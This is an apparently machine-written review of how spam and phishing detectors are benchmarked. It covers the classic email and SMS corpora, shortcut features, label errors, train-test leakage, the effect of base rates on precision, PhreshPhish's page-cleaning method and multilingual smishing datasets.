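# Benchmarks for the adversarial robustness of spam and phishing detectors

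## How spam and phishing detectors are tested today

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging. Phishing uses a message or web page to deceive someone into giving up credentials, money or access. Phishing by SMS is called smishing, and phishing by QR code is called quishing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 193,407 phishing complaints in 2024, more than for any other crime, according to *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026).

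A detector is any system that labels a message or page as spam, phishing or legitimate. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of messages with known labels. They train the detector on one part of the collection, run it on the rest and count the mistakes. Published scores above 99% are common. A benchmark for adversarial robustness is a harder test that measures how well the detector classifies messages an attacker has rewritten to get past it.

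Spam and phishing overlap more than the two definitions suggest. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Spam Track* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005), which describes the spam contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), defines spam as unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. Most phishing fits that description. *Cleaning a Mail Corpus*, the rules for contributors to the open-source filter SpamAssassin, explicitly counts phishing as spam. A score for "spam detection" may therefore cover phishing, and some scores for "phishing detection" are based mostly on spam.

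### What goes in and what comes out

An email travels as a single text file. Headers at the top record the sender, the recipient, the subject and the mail servers along the route. The body comes next, often in both plain text and HTML, and may contain links. Any attachments follow in encoded form. The file does not include the landing page behind a link, so a detector has to fetch that page to analyze it.

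Few detectors use all of this. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, describe a fairly typical first step. Their software decodes the file, joins the subject to the body, strips out the HTML tags and cuts the result to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate pattern search collects the links. Everything after that works from a list of links and a string of text, and words inside an image or an attached PDF appear in neither. The choice of input makes a large difference to the result: on the authors' merged test set the link classifier alone reached an F1 score of 0.55, the text classifier alone 0.95 and the two together 0.99. (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1; the formula comes below.)

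A detector under test usually outputs a yes-or-no verdict and a score. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, required both from every filter, with a "spamminess" score for how likely the message was to be spam. The score lets a tester move the threshold afterwards and see how many more false alarms come with catching more spam.

### The main kinds of detector

Word-frequency classifiers are the oldest kind that learns from examples. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, set out the classic version in 2000. The filter turns each message into a row of ones and zeros, one for each word on a list, according to whether the word occurs. The list holds the words whose presence gives most information about the label in the training mail. The filter then applies Bayes' theorem:

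P(spam | words) = P(spam) × ∏ P(wordᵢ | spam) ÷ Σ over both classes of [P(class) × ∏ P(wordᵢ | class)]

Multiplying the word probabilities is valid only if words occur independently within each class. They don't, but the assumption lets the filter estimate each probability by counting. A related method in current use scores each term by how often it occurs in the message and how rare it is in the collection (TF-IDF), then combines the scores using learned weights in a logistic regression. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained such a model on 20,000 words and word pairs in under 90 seconds.

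Transformers are neural networks that represent each word using the words around it. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled mail. Ahmed and Pourmoafi fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's 2018 model BERT, on 50,000 emails. It was slightly more accurate than the word-frequency model on ordinary test mail (99.04% against 98.59%) but required much more computing.

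Other detectors examine the link or the page. The simplest is a blacklist of known bad addresses, which rarely flags a legitimate site but cannot recognise a new malicious one. *Every Character Counts* (Chiper and Ionescu, 2025) cites an early test in which blacklists were at most 23% accurate when an attack began. *From Past to Present* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the more elaborate methods by whether they examine the address, the page's HTML, its scripts, its appearance, or some mixture. Brand-matching detectors, which use appearance, keep a reference list of logos and page designs. They render the suspect page, find the closest match and compare the domain with those the brand owns. A bank's login form on a domain that the bank does not own counts as phishing. The method needs a working page and cannot detect imitations of a brand missing from its list.

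An operator can prompt a general-purpose language model to classify a message without first training the model on labelled mail. Berjawi and colleagues cite F1 scores on SpamAssassin's public mail of 0.95 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 0.90 for Google's older Flan-T5. Neither figure is a reliable indication of how a detector built on a 2026 model would perform. The SpamAssassin mail has also been on the open web since 2002, so GPT-4's training data may well have included it.

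### The basic measures

Ahmed and Pourmoafi held back 16,451 emails to test their word-frequency model. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged as phishing | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled phishing | 8,427 | 108 | 8,535 |
| Labelled legitimate | 124 | 7,792 | 7,916 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector catches, here 8,427 of 8,535, or 98.7%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 8,427 of 8,551, or 98.5%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the detector flags, here 124 of 7,916, or 1.6%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.986.

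The base rate is the share of malicious items in the traffic or the test set. Here it is 51.9%, far above the 2% that Ahmed and Pourmoafi assume for an illustrative organisation. At a 2% base rate, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 56%.

None of these measures takes account of how much worse one mistake is than the other. Androutsopoulos and colleagues did so with a cost factor, λ: blocking a legitimate message counts as λ times as bad as letting a spam message through. If the filter deletes what it blocks, they suggest λ = 999. They then divided the cost of having no filter by the cost of having one:

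total cost ratio = spam messages ÷ (λ × blocked legitimate messages + missed spam)

When the ratio is below 1, the user is better off without the filter. One version of their filter had a ratio of 0.23 despite seemingly respectable precision (99.4%) and recall (74%). Those figures imply that it blocked only about two of 2,412 legitimate messages, but each counted for 999 points, which was enough to bring the ratio below 1.

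An adversarial sample is a malicious message that someone has altered to escape detection but that still works on its human target. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can query. Ahmed and Pourmoafi assume an attacker who can reword an email but has no access to the model's weights, training data or confidence scores. The attacker in Chiper and Ionescu's tests can submit messages, see the predicted class and alter up to 10% of the characters. Robustness figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even when the detectors themselves are comparable. Both of Ahmed and Pourmoafi's models fell to about 64% accuracy on altered emails.

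Drift is change over time in attacks or legitimate messages that makes older training data less useful. Because of drift, SpamAssassin's developers ask contributors not to submit spam older than two months.

### The corpora most papers still use

Privacy has limited the public data for testing detectors from the start. Androutsopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2000 that nobody can publish a user's incoming mail without violating that user's privacy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *PEEK* that security vendors do not share the phishing emails victims report to them. The public collections therefore come from mailing lists, volunteers, spam traps and one company's emails, which were released after a scandal.

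| Corpus | Period of the mail | Language | Legitimate | Spam or phishing |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ling-Spam | up to 2000 | English | 2,412 | 481 |
| Enron | about 1999–2002 | English | about 500,000 | none |
| SpamAssassin | mostly 2002–2003 | English | 4,150 | 1,897 |
| TREC 2005 | made to match Enron's | English | 39,399 | 52,790 |
| TREC 2006 (main part) | 2006 | mostly English | 12,910 | 24,912 |
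| TREC 2007 | 2007 | mostly English | 25,220 | 50,199 |
| CEAS 2008 | 2008 | mostly English | 17,312 | 21,842 |
| Nazario | mid-2000s to 2025 | mostly English | none | varies by paper |
| UCI SMS | up to about 2011 | English | 4,827 | 747 |

Androutsopoulos and colleagues built the Ling-Spam corpus by combining messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists with spam that one of them had received, after removing the spam's attachments and HTML tags. They admitted that the legitimate messages were more topic-specific than those in a normal inbox and offered the corpus as a stopgap "until better public corpora become available".

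The US energy regulator released the Enron mail to the public while investigating the company. Klimt and Yang, in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 raw messages from 158 users. The version in the Library of Congress catalogue, *Enron email dataset* (2015), has about half a million messages and no attachments, and its curators deleted some messages at the request of former employees. It contains no labelled attacks, so *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* introduced six derived sets, which combine the legitimate mail of particular Enron users with fresh spam and preserve the order in which messages arrived. Many later papers that report a number of malicious emails in "Enron" presumably mean a derived set like these.

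SpamAssassin's public corpus is largely one developer's correspondence, public postings and newsletters, with full headers. Its 250 "hard" legitimate messages resemble spam in their markup or phrasing. According to the maintainer's notes, by January 2006, 41 of the legitimate messages contained a link to an address that had since been blocklisted, probably because the domain had changed hands. A detector that looks up links live will therefore get different results for these messages than it would have when they arrived.

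TREC supplied large corpora. The University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* lists 92,189 messages with a chronological index. The legitimate mail comes from Enron, and according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006), the organisers altered the spam so that it appeared to have reached the same recipients and servers in the same period as the legitimate mail. The 2006 edition drew on real accounts and on honeypots, which are addresses that the organisers published as bait. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, also reports a separate Chinese corpus of 64,620 messages, which is larger than the English one, but the merged sets described below leave it out. The CEAS 2008 corpus comes from a live filtering contest at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam.

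The Nazario corpus contains real phishing emails and no legitimate mail, and papers report different sizes for it. The count is 1,565 emails in Chiper and Ionescu, 4,555 in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), 4,818 in *PhishSigma++* (2026), and 11,527 in Winokur and colleagues. Two scores reported on Nazario may therefore come from quite different emails. For text messages, the usual choice is the SMS Spam Collection in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. It contains 5,574 English texts, partly from a British complaints website and partly from older research collections.

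### Old mail in new pools

These collections are still heavily used, usually mixed together. In 2025, Chiper and Ionescu merged eleven sets, including CEAS 2008, Enron, Ling-Spam, Nazario, SpamAssassin and all three TREC years, and reported a total of 227,973 emails. They removed duplicates and split the rest into training, validation and test parts. These parts add up to 232,769 emails, more than the starting total, so the exact contents of the test part are somewhat uncertain.

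Ahmed and Pourmoafi's July 2026 pool has 82,255 emails from six sources: CEAS 2008, Enron, Ling-Spam, Nazario, SpamAssassin and a set of Nigerian advance-fee frauds. They label 42,675 of the emails as phishing, but judging by Chiper and Ionescu's counts for the same six names, roughly nine in ten of those would be ordinary spam. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) uses a similar pool but relabels the positive class as spam, while *PhishSigma++* explicitly counts SpamAssassin's spam as malicious.

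Merging also discards the best feature of the TREC design, which was testing filters on messages in order of arrival. TREC showed each filter one message at a time and, in the basic test, revealed the true label after the filter had classified it, so the filter never learned from later mail. Ahmed and Pourmoafi split their pool at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their detector can therefore learn from a 2008 message before classifying one from 2002, which is impossible for a deployed filter.

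Overlap between training and test data can be hard to spot. In September 2026, Berjawi and colleagues trained on TREC 2005 to 2007, SpamAssassin, CEAS 2008 and three other datasets, after removing all non-English text. They then tested on two collections they call entirely disjoint from the training data. The malicious mail in those collections dates from 2015 to 2025, which is an improvement on a random split. But the legitimate mail in both collections comes from Enron, as does the legitimate mail in TREC 2005, one of the training sets.

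Newer datasets fix some of these problems but have drawbacks of their own. Winokur and colleagues compared eleven public resources and found none that combined workplace themes, matched phishing and legitimate emails, controlled cues, and tests on both people and machines. They used ChatGPT 5.2 to build one that did, but its "legitimate" emails were never sent in the course of work.

### What a realistic test set needs

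A benchmark score has to indicate how well a detector will handle future mail from senders who are trying to evade it. A test corpus must meet five requirements to make this possible, and none of the classic corpora meets them all.

- Sound labels and splits guard against a detector that scores well by telling old spam from old office mail, or by recognising near-copies of its training messages.
- Mixed languages guard against a detector that works in English and fails on a message in another language, or on one that switches language halfway.
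- Text joined with image or QR content guards against a detector that passes a harmless-looking body while the bait is in the picture.
- Recorded adaptation, meaning a log of successive attack variants with the defence each one faced, the feedback the attacker saw and the result, guards against mistaking resistance to one fixed set of tricks for resistance to a person who keeps trying.
- Renewal over time guards against a score that stays high only because the test mail has stayed the same.

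## Labels, shortcuts, leakage and the real share of phishing

During training, a detector learns whatever separates the two labels. If all the legitimate mail in a corpus comes from one company and all the phishing from a collector's archive, the detector can separate them by the company's name, the names of employees, the years in the dates, the line breaks or the headers. None of these has anything to do with phishing. Researchers call such features shortcuts or artifacts. A test set drawn at random from the same corpus contains the same shortcuts, so a detector that relies on them scores as well as one that recognises attacks.

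### Shortcuts in public datasets

Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) published an unusually clear case in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*. They pooled three public datasets into 53,973 messages and trained a logistic regression using 5,000 words and word pairs as features. The model was 95.4% accurate on a random fifth of the pool. They then listed its strongest weights, where a positive weight pushes a message towards "phishing" and a negative one towards "legitimate".

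| Kind of word | Pushes towards | Words, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Names from Enron | legitimate | enron (−5.42), vince (−4.87), houston (−3.41) |
| Office routine | legitimate | schedule (−3.95), attach (−3.67), meeting (−3.12) |
| Other | legitimate | language (−4.23) |
| Links and websites | phishing | http (7.12), click (4.21), site (3.45) |
| Bulk advertising | phishing | remove (5.89), med (3.98), medication (3.12) |
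| Other | phishing | info (4.56) |

The model's two strongest signs of legitimate mail are the words "Enron", the name of a bankrupt energy company, and "Vince", the first name of someone who worked there. "Houston", Enron's home city, ranks sixth. Chakravorty and colleagues flag all three words as bias from the Enron mail. An attacker would lower the phishing score simply by hiding "Enron" and "Vince" in a footer, while legitimate mail from a company with no connection to Houston would not benefit from the model's use of that word.

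Among the signs of phishing, "http" has the largest weight, even though the software deletes web addresses before training. Presumably the deletion pattern missed some malformed addresses, most of which were in malicious mail. If so, the model's strongest sign of phishing is partly the result of a formatting accident.

Missing fields can also reveal the source. Baselight's *Phish No More* describes a popular bundle of six email corpora. The Enron and Ling-Spam files in it contain only a subject, a body and a label, while the CEAS 2008, Nazario, Nigerian fraud and SpamAssassin files also have the sender, recipient and date. A detector that reads every column can learn that a message without a date never comes from the Nazario or Nigerian fraud files, which are entirely malicious.

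Web page datasets have a similar problem. Many take their legitimate examples mainly from homepages, according to Hacettepe University's *Phish360*, a collection of 10,748 pages from 2020 to 2023. Homepage addresses are short, so a detector can learn that a long address means phishing. Phish360 includes legitimate login pages to counter this.

To estimate how much of a detector's score the source corpus could explain, one can label each message with the more common class in its corpus. Judging by the corpora's class counts, this rule would be right roughly 60% of the time on the six-corpus pool that Ahmed and Pourmoafi used, so the corpus name is a fairly weak shortcut in that pool. The stronger shortcuts are inside the corpora, since Enron and Ling-Spam each combine legitimate mail from one source with spam from another.

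### Testing on a corpus the detector has never seen

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, tested how much detectors depend on their source using the same six corpora. They chose two simple detectors, both working from TF-IDF word scores: a logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. They trained and tested these in three arrangements:

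- on all six corpora pooled together, as most papers do
- on one corpus, with the test on a different one
- on five corpora, with the test on the sixth

When detectors were trained on one corpus and tested on another, their F1 scores varied substantially with the pair of corpora. Training on five corpora and testing on the sixth gave better results, with F1 between 0.82 and 0.90 for logistic regression and between 0.76 and 0.89 for the support vector classifier. Ahmed and Pourmoafi's logistic regression had an F1 of 0.986 on a random split of the same six sources. The two studies may have prepared the mail differently, so the gap is approximate, but it is too large to ignore.

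Even the leave-one-out scores need careful interpretation. Nazario contains no legitimate mail, so a detector tested on it alone cannot raise a false alarm. Its precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall. A tester can add legitimate mail from another collection, but then the two classes again come from different sources, which was the original problem.

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also trained the two models to name the corpus a message came from, and the models were right 97.2% and 98.1% of the time. If the corpora were at full size, always guessing CEAS 2008, the largest, would be right a little under half the time. A phishing detector trained on the same mail might still ignore these traces of the source, so the authors inspected the most heavily weighted features, removed suspected artifacts and masked others. They conclude that the detectors rely partly on corpus markers, dates,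 headers, and terms from links and domains.

A strange domain name can be both a trace of one collector's archive and a real sign of an attack. If masking it lowers the detector's score, the tester cannot tell whether the detector has lost a clue to the archive or evidence of phishing.

Their remaining experiments varied the share of phishing in the training and test mail. Detectors trained on mail with a lot of phishing kept a high recall at a fixed threshold, but their recall fell sharply under an alert budget, which caps how many messages the operator can flag. For example, a mail system might receive 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them phishing, and have staff who can review 200 alerts. A detector with 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate would raise about 2,100 alerts. The operator would have to raise the threshold enough to remove nine in ten of those alerts, which may also remove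 many real attacks. When attacks became common, detectors trained on mail with little phishing raised few false alarms but missed many more attacks, and their probability estimates became less reliable.

The best protection against source shortcuts is to take both classes from the same inboxes over the same months. Privacy often rules this out, but benchmark developers can at least publish a leave-one-source-out score beside the pooled one. They can also report how well a simple classifier tells the sources of the legitimate mail apart. Because this test uses only legitimate mail, it can detect traces of the source without mixing them with signs of phishing.

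### What counts as phishing

Changing how the data is split cannot fix wrong or vague labels. In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) narrowed 562 papers down to 100 on phishing email detection and read those in full. Most relied on the same eight datasets, which often label ordinary spam as phishing. For example, one SpamAssassin message offers a vacation package and a Pentium PC to readers who follow a link. The message is spam, but a detector can learn to catch others like it without learning anything about fake login pages.

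Chakravorty and colleagues' model gives weight to "remove", "med" and "medication", which are typical of bulk advertising, especially for pharmacies. When the researchers wrote a harmless shop promotion offering 50% off for the weekend, both of their models classified it as phishing with over 90% confidence. Chakravorty and colleagues attribute this to the urgent tone that advertising and phishing share. The labels probably contribute too, since a model trained on pharmacy advertising labelled as phishing may learn to flag other promotions.

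Pajola and colleagues found that papers often cite a copy of a dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle instead of the original. In one case the Kaggle page listed no source, and only a user's comment identified the emails as Enron's. Nobody can check a label without knowing who assigned it and on what evidence. A benchmark should therefore label spam, phishing and legitimate mail separately and record where each label came from. Users can still merge spam with either of the other classes, but they will have to say so.

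Even the coding of the labels can go wrong. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* uses two public sets of web addresses that both code legitimate as 1 and phishing as 0, and flips the labels to match the usual convention. Chakravorty and colleagues seem to have missed a similar reversal. Their description of the test set gives 4,407 legitimate and 6,388 phishing messages, but their results have the two counts swapped. One of their three datasets supposedly has 747 legitimate and 4,825 phishing emails, which are almost exactly the counts for the UCI text-message collection with the labels reversed. The published scores fit the counts in the results, so they are probably sound, but the pooled data would then be about 41% phishing, not 59%, and a tenth of the "emails" would be text messages.

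### How PhreshPhish captures and cleans pages

A web page can change between being reported and being saved by a researcher, which makes it harder to keep labels accurate. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) at the software company OpenText built the *PhreshPhish* dataset to address this problem. They collected pages from July 2024 to December 2025. The dataset covers web pages, not emails, but most of its methods would work for either.

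Their phishing addresses come mainly from three feeds of reported attacks: PhishTank, the Anti-Phishing Working Group's eCrime eXchange and Netcraft. The legitimate addresses come from the anonymised browsing records of more than six million users of Webroot security software, and from Google searches for brands that phishers often imitate. Pages that people visit are closer to what a deployed detector has to classify than pages from a general web crawl.

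The system opens each phishing address within minutes of the report. It uses a real Chrome browser on Windows because a simple crawler does not run the scripts that build many pages. The machines vary their network addresses and browser identities to counter cloaking, in which a phishing site shows its real page to likely victims and a harmless one to suspected researchers.

Captures still fail when the hosting company has replaced the page with a takedown notice, or when the site redirects to the genuine bank, demands a CAPTCHA, blocks visitors from the wrong country or returns an error. The saved page is then harmless, but it keeps the feed's phishing label. If the data contains enough of these pages, a detector can learn to treat "404 Not Found" as a sign of phishing. It will then score well on a test set with the same labelling errors.

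Dalton and colleagues remove failed captures in two stages. The first is automatic. The software merges duplicate addresses, drops entries with no HTML, and deletes pages with words such as "forbidden", "not found", "suspended" or "just a moment" in the title. In the second stage, a person inspects pages in groups:

1. The software converts each page to TF-IDF scores and compares them with a set of random directions. For each direction it records only whether the result is positive or negative. Similar pages tend to get the same pattern of signs, so pages with the same pattern form a group. A second grouping uses page titles.
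2. Starting with the largest group, a person looks at one representative page and decides whether it is a failed capture.
3. If it is, the software deletes that page and all its close neighbours.
4. The work stops when the time runs out, typically after one to three hours.

This lets one person clean hundreds of thousands of pages in an afternoon, but one wrong decision affects every neighbour, and the reviewer may never look at small groups. The title filter can also delete phishing pages. "Account Suspended" is a hosting company's notice, but it is also a plausible headline for a fake bank page, and the filter deletes both. "Just a moment" appears on pages that check whether the visitor is human, and phishers increasingly hide their pages behind such checks. Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that the pages they captured may be easier to detect than the ones they missed.

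### An audit of two older datasets

The authors then applied the same cleaning to two earlier public datasets with about an hour of human inspection for each. One comes from a 2022 paper by Aljofey and colleagues, and the other is called Crawling2024. These are the results for the phishing samples:

| | Aljofey and colleagues | Crawling2024 | PhreshPhish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Samples at the start | 27,280 | 26,687 | 250,002 |
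| No HTML | 1,843 | 1,427 | 0 |
| Error page or similar, by title | 12,715 | 6,322 | 0 |
| Rejected after human inspection | 3,324 | 3,945 | 2,418 |
| Share rejected | 65.5% | 43.8% | 0.97% |

The comparison favors PhreshPhish because Dalton and colleagues wrote the rules and had already used them to clean that dataset, so it was bound to have no automatic rejections. Its 0.97% measures how much more a second pass finds, not the share of wrong labels. In an independent audit, people from outside the project would check a random sample from each dataset without knowing which one it came from.

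The figures for the older datasets should still concern anyone who has trained on them. About 71% of the rejections in the Aljofey set are for titles such as "404 Not Found", and another 10% are for entries with no HTML. Most of these rejections are hard to dispute. The paper's further estimate, that complete cleaning would leave only about 3,200 of the 27,280 phishing pages, is less reliable. It assumes that the uninspected groups are as bad as the inspected ones, but the inspection began with the largest groups, and error pages form large groups because they look alike.

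Cleaning can also introduce shortcuts. To protect privacy, Dalton and colleagues removed the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, from legitimate addresses but left it in phishing ones. A detector could therefore learn that a question mark means phishing. Two of the four detectors in their tests use short runs of characters from the address as features, so they could easily learn this shortcut. Removing the query string from both classes would eliminate it but would also discard some real information about attacks.

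The source of the legitimate pages also affects address length. In PhreshPhish, the median legitimate address has 55 characters and the median phishing address has 39, whereas in homepage-based datasets the legitimate addresses tend to be shorter. Detectors trained on the two kinds of dataset could therefore learn opposite rules.

### Keeping copies out of the test set

Leakage is information shared between training and test data that makes a detector look better than it is. Phishing datasets are especially prone to it because attackers reuse phishing kits, ready-made packages containing a whole fake site. Two pages built from one kit may differ only in their address. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector can classify the test page correctly just by remembering the training page.

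The comparison tables for Hacettepe University's Phish360 suggest that repeated addresses and domains can raise a detector's score. In an older dataset, PWD2016, apparently only 38% of the phishing addresses and 18% of their domains are distinct, and the team's detector scored 100%. On Phish360, where the shares are 98% and 74%, it was 98% accurate. The pattern is loose, since the detector also exceeded 99% on a dataset with no repeated addresses, although only 26% of that dataset's phishing domains are distinct. Phish360 requires each combination of address, HTML and screenshot to be unique, but its recommended split is random, so slightly different pages from one campaign can still appear in both the training and test sets.

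PhreshPhish has two safeguards against leakage. The test set consists of the latest 30% of the pages, so the detector never trains on pages newer than those it is tested on. The software then compares each test page with the training pages and discards it if their TF-IDF scores are too similar. The paper describes this filter correctly, but its printed pseudocode adds the matching training page to the test set where it should keep the test page. Pages from the same phishing kit can still end up in both sets, because Dalton and colleagues usually cannot tell which kit produced a page, and new wording or a different brand may make a page different enough to pass the filter.

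A further filter removes near-copies within the test set, and its effect appears to be very large. The dataset card on Hugging Face lists 76,876 phishing pages in the test set. Subtracting the training pages from the total that Dalton and colleagues report leaves about 28,500 phishing pages in the final benchmark. That is a drop of more than 60%, while the number of legitimate pages barely changed. A difficulty filter also removes some pages, but at most a tenth of the whole set, so most of the missing pages must have been near-copies of one another. A score on the unfiltered test set therefore counts some attacks many times, and a detector that recognises a few popular kits gets credit for each copy.

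### Making the test harder

The difficulty filter removes a random selection of the easy phishing pages, defined as those to which a classifier trained on the training set gives a phishing score above 0.85. The aim is reasonable, since a test that every detector passes cannot rank them, but the choice of classifier affects the ranking.

Suppose detectors A and B each catch 900 of 1,000 phishing pages but make unrelated mistakes. The filter uses A to find easy pages and drops 300 of them. A caught all 300, so its score falls to 600 of 700, or 86%. B caught only about 270 of them, so it scores about 630 of 700, or 90%. The two detectors were equally good before the filter, but B now leads by four points. Any detector that makes the same mistakes as A also drops to 86%. If the filter drops only 100 pages, the gap is about one point.

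The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If researchers use a classifier to discard pages that look mislabelled, they remove the cases in which that classifier disagrees with the label. This inflates the scores of that classifier and others like it.

Dalton and colleagues describe their filter in two ways. In the main text, it uses a single unnamed classifier and removes 10% "of the entire dataset". In the appendix, it uses the average score of three detectors and removes a tenth of the easy phishing pages. Because most of the benchmark is legitimate, a tenth of the whole set would equal roughly a third of the phishing pages, while a tenth of the easy ones would be less than a tenth of all phishing pages.

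The three detectors in the appendix are a linear classifier, a small neural network and a fine-tuned version of GTE, a BERT-type text model. The authors went on to test all three, along with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model that they prompted without any training on the dataset. If the appendix is right, the filter slightly handicaps the first three against Gemini. GTE still outperformed Gemini, so that result probably holds. Gemini had better precision than the linear classifier and the small network when each detector caught 90% of the phishing, but part of that lead may come from the filter.

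A benchmark that uses models to choose its hard cases can limit the resulting bias by naming those models, leaving them out of the ranking and publishing scores on the unfiltered pages as well. Choosing the cases with several very different models would also help, because the penalty would not fall entirely on one family of detectors.

### Why precision collapses when phishing is rare

The unfiltered PhreshPhish test set is 46% phishing, and many other datasets are close to half, but the share in real traffic is far lower. A short derivation shows why this difference matters.

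Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, and suppose that N messages arrive. Then bN of them are phishing, and the detector catches a share R of those, which is bRN. The other (1 − b)N messages are legitimate, and the detector wrongly flags a share F of those, which is (1 − b)FN. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)

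When half the messages are phishing, a detector with R = 0.9 and F = 0.01 has a precision of 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.005), or about 99%. When 0.05% of them are phishing, a million messages include 500 attacks. The same detector catches 450 of those and wrongly flags 9,995 legitimate messages, so its precision is about 4%.

The PhreshPhish benchmark measures this effect. It includes 975 test sets, drawn from the filtered pages, at five base rates of phishing: 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Each set combines the same roughly 90,000 legitimate pages with a different random sample of phishing pages. At the lowest rate a set contains only about 45 phishing pages, which is why 586 of the 975 sets are at that rate. Repeating the draw reduces the effect of chance in the choice of phishing pages, but not in the choice of legitimate pages, because those are the same in every set.

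The next table compares the formula with the results for GTE, the best of the four detectors. Average precision is roughly the mean precision across all levels of recall.

| Base rate | Formula, R = 0.9 and F = 0.01 | GTE's precision at 90% recall | GTE's average precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 97% | 97% | 0.978 |
| 5% | 83% | 86% | 0.938 |
| 1% | 48% | 54% | 0.876 |
| 0.5% | 31% | 37% | 0.835 |
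| 0.1% | 8% | 16% | 0.688 |
| 0.05% | 4% | 9% | 0.605 |

Solving the formula for F gives GTE a false positive rate between 0.7% and 0.8% at each of the four higher base rates. The detector performs equally well at all four, so the base rate alone explains the fall in precision among them. At the two lowest base rates, the implied false positive rate is about 0.5%. This is probably because precision is averaged over many small test sets, and a few with high precision by chance raise the mean.

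Average precision falls less, from 0.978 to 0.605, because it includes low recall levels, where the detector flags only the pages it scores as most suspicious. At the lowest base rate, a detector set to catch 90% of attacks would have a precision of 9%. To raise that to 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one legitimate page in 20,000.

Chakravorty and colleagues report 95% precision, and their results imply a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 3.4%. With those rates, the formula gives a precision of about 36% at a 2% base rate.

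Dalton and colleagues chose their range of 0.05% to 5% to cover many situations, and they do not report a measured share of phishing in real traffic. No single row of the table is realistic for all detectors, because the share depends on where the detector sits. A filter that receives all of a company's incoming mail gets a higher share of phishing than one that checks only what a blacklist has let through. A benchmark should therefore report recall and the false positive rate at a stated threshold, so that operators can put their own base rate into the formula. The result will still be an estimate, because a blacklist upstream stops familiar attacks, and the detector's recall on the rest may be lower than its recall on the benchmark.

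## Many languages, and messages that mix them

A detector's recall and false positive rate can both change with the language of a message, and most public test data is in English. Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026), in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, examined fourteen public SMS datasets and one email dataset that smishing researchers also use. They report a substantial non-English part in six of the fifteen:

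| Dataset | Language | Messages | Spam or smishing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RevisedIndian | English, with 400 messages in Hindi or Telugu | 4,567 | 1,211 |
| Kor-Smishing | Korean | 43,209 | 615 |
| Bengali SMS Spam | Bengali | 2,602 | 1,403 |
| Bangla Barta | Bengali | 2,772 | 924 |
| MOZ-Smishing | Mozambican Portuguese | 2,561 | at least 324 |
| NUS Corpus, Chinese part | Chinese | 31,465 | unlabelled |

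RevisedIndian is 91% English and the Chinese messages have no labels, which leaves four usable sets in three languages. The review covered only English-language papers, so it may have missed some datasets. But the English sets are less varied than their number suggests. For example, 4,753 of the 5,971 messages in Mendeley Smishing are also in the UCI collection.

The non-English sets have their own shortcuts. In Kor-Smishing, the average legitimate message has 41 characters and the average smishing message has 296, so a rule that flags long messages might do well without using any Korean words. MOZ-Smishing is unusual because none of its smishing messages contains a link, though at least 324 contain a phone number. A detector that relies on links would have no basis for flagging these messages.

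Some datasets are in English because researchers removed everything else. The sources for *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022) included a collection of 77,039 messages in English, Hindi and apparently Hindi in Latin letters. The researchers ran two language identifiers over their pool and deleted the messages that either tool classed as non-English. The final set has 53,286 messages, all supposedly English. Berjawi and colleagues filtered their training emails similarly. A filter that assigns one language to each message handles mixed messages badly, because it keeps or deletes the whole message based on that language.

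### Collections in other languages

The largest multilingual collections come from social media. SpamHunter, released in 2022, searches Twitter for people complaining about a spam text, then extracts the text from the screenshot they attach. It collected about 22,000 spam messages from 2018 to 2021. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and collected 76,577 distinct spam messages in tens of languages, dating from January 2018 to September 2023.

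Both collections contain only spam. Li and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier with 99.5% recall and 99.3% precision, but they had to combine their spam with other public datasets, presumably to get legitimate messages. If those datasets have no legitimate messages in Thai, for example, the classifier can learn to treat Thai itself as a sign of spam, and it may block Thai users' ordinary messages.

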